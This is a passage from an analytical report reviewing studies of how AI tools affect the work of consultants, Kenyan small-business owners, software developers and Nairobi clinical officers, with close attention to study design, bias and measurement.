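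Different consultants did the two tasks, so the experiments don't show that the same consultant gained on one and lost on the other. But random assignment made the two groups similar, and both used the same version of GPT-4, so the contrast must come from the tasks and from how the graders scored them.

For the shoe questions, consultants could paste GPT-4's text into their answers, and most came close to doing so. The researchers measured how much of the model's wording each consultant kept, on a scale from 0 (every character changed) to 1 (an exact copy). The most common average was about 0.87, which means changing only a few words. Consultants who kept more of the text got higher scores for their answers, and those who received the prompting overview copied more. Copying doesn't prove carelessness, since some consultants may have first improved the text through several rounds of prompting.

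The same habit would lead to errors in the strategy case, because the text contained a wrong recommendation. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner, and they may have saved some of that time by reading the interviews less carefully. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that consultants relied on the model too much. This is the most natural explanation, but they reported the copying measure only for the product experiment, so the evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence for why it fell.

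Whether the model helps or harms performance on a task also depends on how often its users would get the task wrong without it. It harms these consultants' performance on the strategy case because 84.5% of them could solve it alone.

Consultants could also delegate only part of the case. One worked out the recommendation alone, then gave GPT-4 the supporting facts and asked it to draft the memo. The researchers call people who divide the work this way "centaurs" and people who involve the model at every step "cyborgs". The 2023 paper doesn't establish which approach gave better answers. Still, this consultant did the analysis, which a person was likely to get right, and used GPT-4 for the writing, which it did well.

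The scoring may also explain some of the contrast. The shoe questions had no correct answers, so graders could only judge how good the work seemed, and nobody knows whether the better-rated plans would have sold more shoes. Such ratings also rose in the strategy case, by 18% with GPT-4 and 25% with GPT-4 and the overview. If the researchers had rated the memos without checking the recommendation, GPT-4 would have appeared to help with both tasks.

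### Wrong answers that read well

The people who rated the memos for coherence did not know which brand was the right choice. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, memos written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10. GPT-4 raised that average by an estimated 1.8 points, or 1.4 with the overview, to around 7. Correct memos written without AI averaged 6.0. A manager used to unaided work would therefore find a typical wrong memo from a GPT-4 user more convincing than a typical correct memo written without AI.

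The comparison among wrong memos is not quite fair. Only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong, compared with about 85 who had GPT-4. The larger group includes people who would have been right without the model, and they may be better writers. This problem doesn't affect the increase in coherence across all memos, because that comparison uses the full randomized groups.

Coherence matters because it can hide errors, which do damage only if nobody catches them. A manager who reviews ten memos can't redo the analysis in each, so they may look for vague reasoning and contradictions instead. This catches some bad work, because people who misunderstand a case often write about it confusingly. But GPT-4 can make the writing clear without correcting the mistake. To find the mistake, the manager would have to go back to the interviews and the spreadsheet, which could take almost as long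 as doing the case.

Coherence was a poor guide to correctness even without AI, so the manager may lose less than it seems. In the group without AI, correct memos scored only about 0.6 points higher for coherence than wrong ones, while scores within the group typically varied by more than 2 points. In the group with GPT-4 alone, wrong memos scored at least as well as correct ones. In the group with the overview, correct memos kept a lead of about 0.7. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether coherence stopped being a clue to correctness. The clearer danger is that a manager keeps the old standard for what a trustworthy memo looks like when nearly every memo now meets it. The experiment did not test whether managers caught fewer errors.

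### The gains of 43% and 17%

The 2023 paper's most widely quoted finding is that GPT-4 improved the work of the weaker half of consultants by 43% and of the stronger half by 17%. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives lower figures for the published version, 31% and 11%. Both pairs of figures seem to show that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong professionals.

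But neither pair compares consultants who had GPT-4 with consultants who did not. According to the note to the figure in the 2023 paper, the bars show each half's scores on two tasks, first planning a new drink in 30 minutes without AI and then the 90-minute shoe task. The published version states that its figure covers only people with GPT-4. Neither the 2023 paper nor the main text of the published version reports the same split for the control group.

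The percentages therefore combine the effect of GPT-4 with the effect of changing tasks. Judging by the published averages, unaided scores probably fell from the first task, about a drink, to the second, about a shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 averaged about 5.8 on the shoe task. If this was 11% better than the drink task for one half and 31% better for the other, they averaged roughly 4.8 on the drink task. The control group should have started at about the same level, because assignment was random, yet it averaged 4.4 on the shoe task.

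Regression to the mean would make the weaker half's gain look larger and the stronger half's look smaller. On average across all three groups, a consultant who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only 0.17 points higher on the shoe task. Luck on a half-hour test, real differences between the tasks, and a narrower range of scores on the second task may each explain part of this. Whatever the cause, most of the initial gap between weak and strong consultants would have disappeared by the second task if the control group followed the same pattern.

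The hypothetical scores below fit the published averages and the figure of 0.17. GPT-4 adds exactly 1.4 points for everyone.

| | Drink task without AI | Shoe task without AI | Shoe task with GPT-4 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 4.34 | 4.29 | 5.69 | 31% |
| Stronger half | 5.27 | 4.46 | 5.86 | 11% |

The apparent gains match the published ones even though GPT-4 helps both halves equally. The real control group may have behaved differently, because the figure of 0.17 pools consultants with and without AI, and GPT-4 may have weakened the link between the two scores. If GPT-4 users' first scores did not predict their second scores at all, a one-point lead on the drink task would have to predict a lead of about 0.5 points on the shoe task within the control group, because that group is a third of the sample. Even then, about half of the initial gap would have disappeared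 without AI.

GPT-4 probably narrowed the gap between weak and strong consultants, because if most people submit something close to the model's text, their own ability matters less to the result. But we won't know how much until someone compares weak consultants who had GPT-4 with weak consultants who did not. The researchers already have the scores to do that.

### An adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that made that comparison among 640 small business owners in Kenya. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. Their businesses included poultry farms, food stalls and shops that offer printing and internet access. The median owner was 26 and had been running the business for a year. Monthly profits mostly ranged from about $15 to $340.

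Half of the owners got access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. The researchers spent months writing its instructions. It was instructed to answer each question with three to five cheap, practical steps, and an owner could type a number to learn more about a step. The other half received business training guides from the International Labour Organization. These served as a placebo, since earlier research had found that owners rarely use such guides. Only one person in the sample mentioned them when describing changes to the business.

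The researchers surveyed owners three times before the trial and four times after it began, and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. The adviser had no detectable effect on average. But in the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made performance nearly 10% worse for owners who had started below the median, and may have made it more than 15% better for those who had started above it.

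There is better evidence that the adviser hurt the weaker owners than that it helped the stronger ones. After correcting for the number of effects they tested, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between the two groups. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the adviser had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

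Regression to the mean doesn't explain this pattern, because the researchers compared weak owners who had the adviser with weak owners who did not. A greater worry is that the figures come from the owners' own reports, not audited accounts. If the adviser led some owners to keep better records, for instance, reported profits could change even if actual profits did not.

It is also unclear how familiar these owners were with AI. Otis and colleagues' appendix shows that 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week, but their later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, states that 80% had never used any generative AI. If the appendix is right, the trial measured what a specially instructed adviser added for owners, many of whom could already consult ChatGPT.

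### What the weaker owners did differently

Weaker owners could have done worse because they asked different questions, received worse answers or chose less well among the suggestions. In an early version of their paper, Otis and colleagues favored the first explanation, that weaker owners sought help with harder problems, which would have been selection by task. They abandoned this view after analyzing the messages more fully.

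Weaker and stronger owners used the adviser in much the same way. According to Otis and colleagues, 90% of the weaker owners and 86% of the stronger ones asked it at least one question. The median number of messages was 9 for the weaker owners and 8 for the stronger ones. The two groups asked about similar topics and received answers of almost the same length, and the median owner in each group received 15 suggestions. Both groups also seem to have acted on the advice, because words from the adviser's answers tended to reappear in the owners' descriptions of what they had changed.

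The latest explanation is that the two groups chose differently among similar suggestions. Weaker owners more often took generic advice to cut prices or advertise, which can reduce margins or raise costs without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners found ideas that suited their businesses. For example, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

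The survey data support part of this account. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising among their changes, and access to the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points. Access had no significant effect on the share among stronger owners, but 55% of those without the adviser mentioned these tactics, slightly more than among weaker owners who had it. The tactics can't be bad for every business. They may hurt a shop with thin margins and help one with loyal customers, or the weaker owners may have carried them out badly.

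The researchers did not randomize which suggestions people received or followed, so the evidence on choices is much weaker than the evidence on the overall effect. Broad topic labels could also hide important differences between questions. Two owners who ask how to attract customers would get the same label even if one has a good product that nobody knows about and the other has a product nobody wants. Stronger owners may also have had more money to carry out the better ideas, in which case their apparent good judgment would partly reflect their cash. The data make the original explanation less likely, but they don't prove that poor judgment caused the losses.

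### Tasks that researchers set and questions that users choose

In the consulting experiments, the researchers chose the problem, supplied all the relevant documents and graded the written answers. In Kenya, the owners had to decide what to ask, describe their business, choose among the answers and put one into practice, and the result then depended on how customers responded. A weak consultant could do well on the shoe task by copying GPT-4's answer, but a weak business owner had to pick from suggestions that ranged from useful to harmful.

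This may be why the weakest people appear to gain most in one kind of study and lose in the other. Customer support resembles the shoe task in that the agent can send the assistant's suggested reply unchanged. Otis and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that earlier experiments mostly used well-defined tasks in which the suggestions were uniformly good or bad. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies also differ in country, type of work and measure of success.

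GPT-4 and the adviser may also have replaced different things. Every consultant had to name a brand, so GPT-4 replaced a decision that the consultant would have made anyway. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales might otherwise have left prices alone. If so, the alternative to the adviser's suggestion of discounts was to do nothing, which can be the better choice for a shop with thin margins. A test of the adviser's accuracy would miss this, because the suggestion is sensible for many shops.

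Studies that assign tasks can also fail to show whether users would avoid harmful uses or seek them out. The consultants were given GPT-4 for a case designed to mislead it. At work, they might never have used it for such a case, or they might have used it constantly. Neither experiment measured this, because the researchers chose which tasks the consultants could delegate.

Both studies used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models. A current model might well combine the interviews with the spreadsheet and solve the strategy case, so the fall from 84.5% to 60% is weak evidence of how accurate consultants who use AI are now. The published version acknowledges that a new model can move any given task to the side of the boundary where AI helps. It also cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that AI tends to bring larger gains when people create content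 than when they make decisions. This fits the contrast between the shoe plans and the strategy case, though the review also mostly reflects older systems.

Better models would presumably give Kenyan business owners fewer bad suggestions, but a model can't determine whether a shop can afford a discount without data on its margins. The owners' questions averaged only 13 or 14 words. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers suggest giving AI advisers access to a firm's accounts and information about its competitors, so that the system can discard generic advice before the owner has to choose.

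## Software developers with coding assistants

Large software projects keep detailed records of who made each change, when, and often who reviewed it. Even so, two of the largest studies of coding assistants reached different results about who gains. In trials at three companies, less experienced developers seemed to gain most, but on the code-sharing site GitHub, only senior developers produced more. The first of two trials by METR found that AI slowed experts down, and the second had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

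### Trials at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. The trials tested GitHub Copilot as it existed in 2022 and 2023, an advanced autocomplete for code. Microsoft owns GitHub, and two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft.

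The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review before they are added to the main code. Among developers who used Copilot because of the offer, this number rose by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. The estimate is imprecise despite the thousands of participants because output varies so much. A given developer completed no pull requests in well over half of all weeks.

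The pooled figure depends mostly on Microsoft's estimate. The separate estimates were gains of 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Pooling gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Microsoft's gets about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer's gets about 6%, even though the manufacturer had the most developers. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was a 39% fall, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it would lower the pooled gain to 21%.

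The 26% estimate is the effect of using Copilot. Being offered it had a much smaller effect, because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails months later. Before the control groups got Copilot too, developers at Microsoft and Accenture who were offered it completed 4.7% more pull requests than those who weren't, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

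Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Cui and colleagues split its developers at the median time with the company, which was between two and four years. By the end of the period the data covered, 81.6% of the newer employees had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of the longer-serving ones. Using Copilot raised completed pull requests by 39% for newer employees and 13% for longer-serving ones. A gap this large would appear about one time in five even if Copilot helped both groups equally (p = 0.21).

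The effect of access differed more sharply, at +15% for newer employees and −5% for longer-serving ones, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. But both figures are hard to believe, because the estimates for those months imply that the offer raised adoption at Microsoft by only about 18 percentage points on average. Even if it raised adoption among newer employees by 25 points, Copilot would have had to increase each adopter's output by 60% to raise the whole group's output by 15%. Longer-serving adopters would have had to lose at least a fifth of their output by using Copilot, even though it was optional.

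Ordinary learning may explain part of this. New employees speed up as they get to know a company's code, while longer-serving ones may move into management and write less. Cui and colleagues describe a single regression in which Copilot's effect differs between the groups. If that regression uses the same weekly trend for both groups, it compares newer employees who were offered Copilot with a mixture of newer and longer-serving ones who were not. The Alibaba results have the same weakness, and comparing newer employees only with each other would remove it.

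### Thirty million changes on GitHub

Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, studied more than 30 million commits (saved changes) to public projects written in Python. Developers rarely label code that AI wrote, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognize it. Their examples of human code were mostly functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable models existed. To produce examples of AI code, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

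By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of the Python functions that American developers published. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing each American developer's output across quarters, after removing changes common to everyone. When developers went from using no AI to using it for 29% of their functions, they made 3.6% more commits. Senior developers accounted for the whole increase, with 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers had no statistically significant gain. The researchers suggest that senior developers understand AI-generated code and spot its mistakes more quickly. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, these developers would catch a larger share of the AI's errors.

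Nobody assigned AI at random in this study. A developer who starts a new project may write more code that quarter and also hand more routine code to AI, in which case some of the output due to the project would be wrongly attributed to AI. Errors in the classifier have the opposite effect, because a noisy measure of AI use makes the link between use and output look weaker than it is. When Daniotti and colleagues corrected for such errors, their estimates rose substantially.

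### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference in the overall gain could come from method. Cui and colleagues also analyzed their data without relying on the lottery, by comparing changes in output between developers who had started using Copilot and those who had not. This method is close to that of Daniotti and colleagues, and it gives a gain of 6% in pull requests instead of 26%. For commits, the outcome in the GitHub study, it gives 7% instead of 14%. The bias can also be upward, as at Accenture, where the comparison without the lottery gave 53%, against 18% with it.

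The estimates also cover different people. The lottery estimate covers developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it and, at Microsoft, kept reminding them. Cui and colleagues point out that these could be junior developers who still read all their emails and have the most to gain, or less active developers with little to gain. The GitHub estimate also covers enthusiasts who took up AI without encouragement.

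The tools and measured outcomes also differ. The Copilot of 2022 mostly completed code that a developer was already writing, so each suggestion was easy to judge. By 2024, developers on GitHub could also ask a chatbot for an entire program, and a beginner might accept one without understanding it. Commits are also a looser measure of work than pull requests, because a commit can just correct a typo, while a company's pull request is usually a task that colleagues expect and review.

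None of this clearly explains why the studies rank novices and experts in opposite orders. The reason may be that they measure experience differently. Cui and colleagues measured time at Microsoft, so a programmer who joined last year after 15 years elsewhere counts as new. Daniotti and colleagues measured years on GitHub, where a newcomer may be a student writing a first program. Many of the "less experienced" developers at Microsoft would probably count as experienced by the GitHub measure.

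The evidence for the reversal may also be weaker than it looks. The difference in the effect of use at Microsoft was not statistically significant. On GitHub, the gain was significant for senior developers but not for beginners, which alone doesn't show that the two gains differ. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that junior developers seem to gain more from AI but that findings for senior developers conflict. Some studies report smaller gains, some no effect, and some a decline, while one found that only experienced developers benefited.

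### A trial with developers who knew their code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Because the developers defined each task before this decision, they could not look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces.

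For 136 of the 246 completed tasks, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time. The outcome was the percentage change in time per task:

$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI not allowed}} - 1.$$

In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it took 1 hour 36 minutes. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists whom Becker and colleagues asked were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

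The developers forecast fairly well which tasks would take longer (a correlation of about 0.6), but they misjudged how AI would affect the time. Using AI was voluntary, so a developer who correctly saw that it slowed them down could have stopped. In screen recordings, developers used AI on about five in six of the tasks that allowed it. Some said it made the work less tiring, which could be a good reason to accept a delay, but they also thought they were saving time.

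Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The researchers warn that the evidence for any single explanation is only suggestive, since the sample is too small to test so many.

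The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew better. This may reconcile the three studies, because experience includes both general skill at judging code and familiarity with a particular codebase. General skill may increase the gain from AI by helping a developer catch the tool's mistakes, while familiarity may reduce it because the developer already knows what to write. A beginner on GitHub has neither, a skilled programmer new to Microsoft has only general skill and so might gain a lot, and METR's developers had plenty of both.

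The GitHub data offer some support for this. Senior developers who used more AI also combined software libraries in ways they hadn't before, which suggests that AI helped them with unfamiliar work. The software company's support agents also gained more on problems they had rarely seen. But none of these studies measured general skill and familiarity separately for the same people, so this remains a hypothesis.

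### The second trial and the tasks that developers withheld

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole task with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
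| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In METR's data, the returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup, but METR considers the later data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The main reason is the selection described earlier. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

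Other problems arose after the random draw. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some said that the quality of their finished work, such as how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, depended on whether AI was allowed.

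A small example shows how withheld and unfinished tasks distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight are ordinary and take 2 hours each with or without AI. Two are large and take 10 hours each without AI but 3 with it. The total is 36 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 39%.

| What the developer does with the two large tasks | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Measured effect |
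|---|---|---|---|
| Submits them and always finishes them | 3.6 hours | 2.2 hours | 39% less time |
| Withholds them | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | No change |
| Submits them but gives up if AI is not allowed | 2.0 hours | 2.2 hours | 10% more time |

The tool is equally useful in all three cases, but it appears to slow the developer down in the last. The analysis of METR's first trial adjusted for how long developers had expected each task to take. Such an adjustment could correct part of the error from unfinished tasks, but no adjustment can account for the time saved on a task the developer never submitted.

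METR thinks its later estimates probably understate the speedup, which is reasonable if developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can, because its developers expected AI to help and it slowed them down. If developers in the later study withheld tasks based on equally bad predictions, the bias could be small. Still, a developer who expects a task to take ten times as long without AI would have to be very wrong for AI to make no difference. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

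### Measuring AI without an unaided group

Unaided work becomes harder to observe as AI becomes part of normal work. METR notes that trials may also become more expensive, because working without AI takes more additional effort as AI improves. Even paying people to work without AI may not fully restore the old comparison. In a reply on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, one of the researchers behind the first trial pointed out that heavy users might become worse at working unaided, which would make AI look more helpful even if it had not improved.

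Since February 2026, METR has tried several alternatives, including estimating time savings from records of seven technical employees' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR found that AI sped up the tasks in these sessions by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, but treats this as a soft upper bound on how much the employees gained. People choose which tasks to give the agent, and some of those tasks may not have been worth doing without it.

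The developer in the example above might never have started the two large tasks without AI. If so, AI led to two extra pieces of work that took 6 hours, rather than saving 14 hours, and the gain depends on what that work is worth. Similarly, a researcher who asks an agent for an interactive chart may save a day compared with building it by hand, but may not have needed the chart. Withheld tasks make the measured time saving too small, but counting every task at its full unaided time can make the gain in valuable work look too large.

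METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate the speed of their work from its value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. These answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

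The most recent alternative keeps random assignment but drops the unaided group. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants each spent eight hours speeding up the same program, which trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

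METR chose the task, so participants could not withhold it, and everyone had an AI model, so fewer people should have had reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either improves on a person working alone. Researchers could try to link several such comparisons back to an earlier trial with an unaided group, but each comparison would hold only for its own tasks and participants, so the errors could add up quickly.

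### Defects, security flaws and review

A developer who completes 26% more pull requests also adds 26% more defects if the defect rate per pull request stays the same. To keep total defects constant, that rate would have to fall by about a fifth. The formula at the start of the report treats the number of decisions as fixed, but coding assistants can increase it.

The randomized trials offer limited evidence on that rate. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that Copilot raised the share of reviewers who approved a pull request by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of successful builds, which are attempts to turn code into a working program, fell by about 17%. Only Microsoft's results can be split by experience. The change in successful builds there was close to zero for newer employees and −3% for those who had been there longer, a difference well within the margin of error. In METR's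 first trial, pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI. But code can build and pass review and still contain a security flaw.

Evidence from companies that use agents is more worrying. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but firms did not complete significantly more of the tasks and projects they tracked. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code needed revision. This suggests that some of the time saved writing code was spent reviewing it.

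Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported similar results from 22,000 developers in May 2026. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), bugs per developer, incidents per pull request and review time all grew several times faster than output. Those figures compare periods, so they can't show how much of the increase AI caused. A separate review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), covers programming in which people describe what they want and AI writes the code. Of 26 comparable sources on defects, 15 were negative, 2 positive and 9 mixed. The review rates this evidence weak, and the counts don't show how large the effects were.

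*Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison by experience. It examines 22,953 pull requests that GitHub developers wrote with AI agents, and divides the developers into a more and a less experienced half. Pull requests from the less experienced half received 4.5 times as many review comments, took 5.2 times as long to resolve and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. They changed only about 1.5 times as many files, so size alone probably doesn't explain all the additional comments.

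These results show that novices' AI-assisted work takes more work to review than experts' does, but they don't establish whether AI made novices' work worse, because the study has no pull requests that the same developers wrote without AI. Novices had lower acceptance rates before AI too. If their unaided work would have needed even more correction, AI could have reduced the time reviewers spent on each pull request but increased their total time by making it easy for novices to submit more.

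The measure of experience is also rough. Asdaque and colleagues divided each person's total commits by the age of their account, so a skilled programmer who works mostly in private counts as a novice. Many of the most active people may run the projects they contribute to and approve their own changes with little discussion. That would lower the number of comments on experts' work even if the code were no better.

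Experience with AI agents may matter separately from experience with programming. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), professional robotics developers worked with and without an agent on two separate days. The agent did not help them finish more tasks, work faster or write code that functioned better. The researchers consider the developers' inexperience with agents a major reason. By the second day, the agent-assisted code had partly caught up in quality and readability, but mostly not in how well it functioned.

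Evidence on security is harder to apply to particular groups. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites research in which about 40% of AI-generated programs for security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. It also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but felt more confident about it. Both results come from models much older than today's. The 40% figure has no human baseline, so it can't show whether AI would add flaws to a project or remove them. The experiment's average doesn't show whether novices or experts were more likely to let flaws through.

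Measuring the effect on safety would require tracking bugs and security flaws after release, for novices and experts, with and without AI. None of these studies does all of that. New trials without AI are now difficult to run, but GitHub still has years of pull requests from before coding agents existed. Asdaque and colleagues could use them to check whether novices' work needed as much correction then, and whether the gap between novices and experts was as wide. These records can't fully replace a control group, because projects and their contributors have changed.

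## Clinical officers in Nairobi primary care

At Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician decides first and an AI system called AI Consult checks the decision during the visit. In most of the earlier cases, the assistant proposed an answer and a person decided whether to use it. Physicians who reviewed Penda's visit notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool, but a randomized trial did not show that these clinicians' patients recovered better.

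Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers therefore provide much of the primary care. They complete a three-year diploma and a supervised internship, then diagnose, prescribe and refer on their own, often with no senior colleague to consult. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, estimates that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

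### How AI Consult raises alerts

In the first version of the tool, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This selection by task leaves out the cases where a clinician is wrong without suspecting it.

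Since January 2025, the system has decided when advice appears. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the steps:

1. The clinician types into the patient's electronic record, which has fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications.
2. When the clinician leaves one of these fields, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It adds instructions that include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of good alerts.
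3. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a checkmark. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the plan or leaves it alone. Any change triggers another check.

At first, Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

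Njeri once saw a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard an abnormal sound. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert was possible only because someone had entered his heart rate, which patients who consult a chatbot themselves may not know.

### Fewer errors in the notes

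From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, across a reported 39,849 visits. The true total seems to be 39,579. Someone probably swapped two digits in the number of visits with AI, which is 20,589 in their paper's table but 20,859 in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

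OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to review a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the written record without knowing whether the clinician had access to AI, and scored four parts of the visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results start in March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

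| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These unaided error rates are very high, which gives the tool many mistakes to catch. They also reflect a strict and rather subjective standard. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The standard shouldn't favor either group, because the physicians did not know which clinicians had AI.

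A more serious problem is that the raters judged the care from written notes alone. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, the visit looks careless on paper, and an alert may prompt the clinician to record it. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore come from better records of the same care. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

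The tool's effect depended on whether clinicians acted on its alerts. The software also ran silently for the comparison group, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference. During this period, an infant with low oxygen died after the system had raised several red alerts, one of which recommended oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were still unreliable.

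Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and told them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of alerts left unresolved fell to 20% with AI and stayed near 40% without it. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% afterward. Clinicians whose managers track unresolved alerts could learn to type whatever clears them, but the blinded physicians' ratings suggest that at least the written plans improved.

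### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency department care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which clinical officers had AI Consult.

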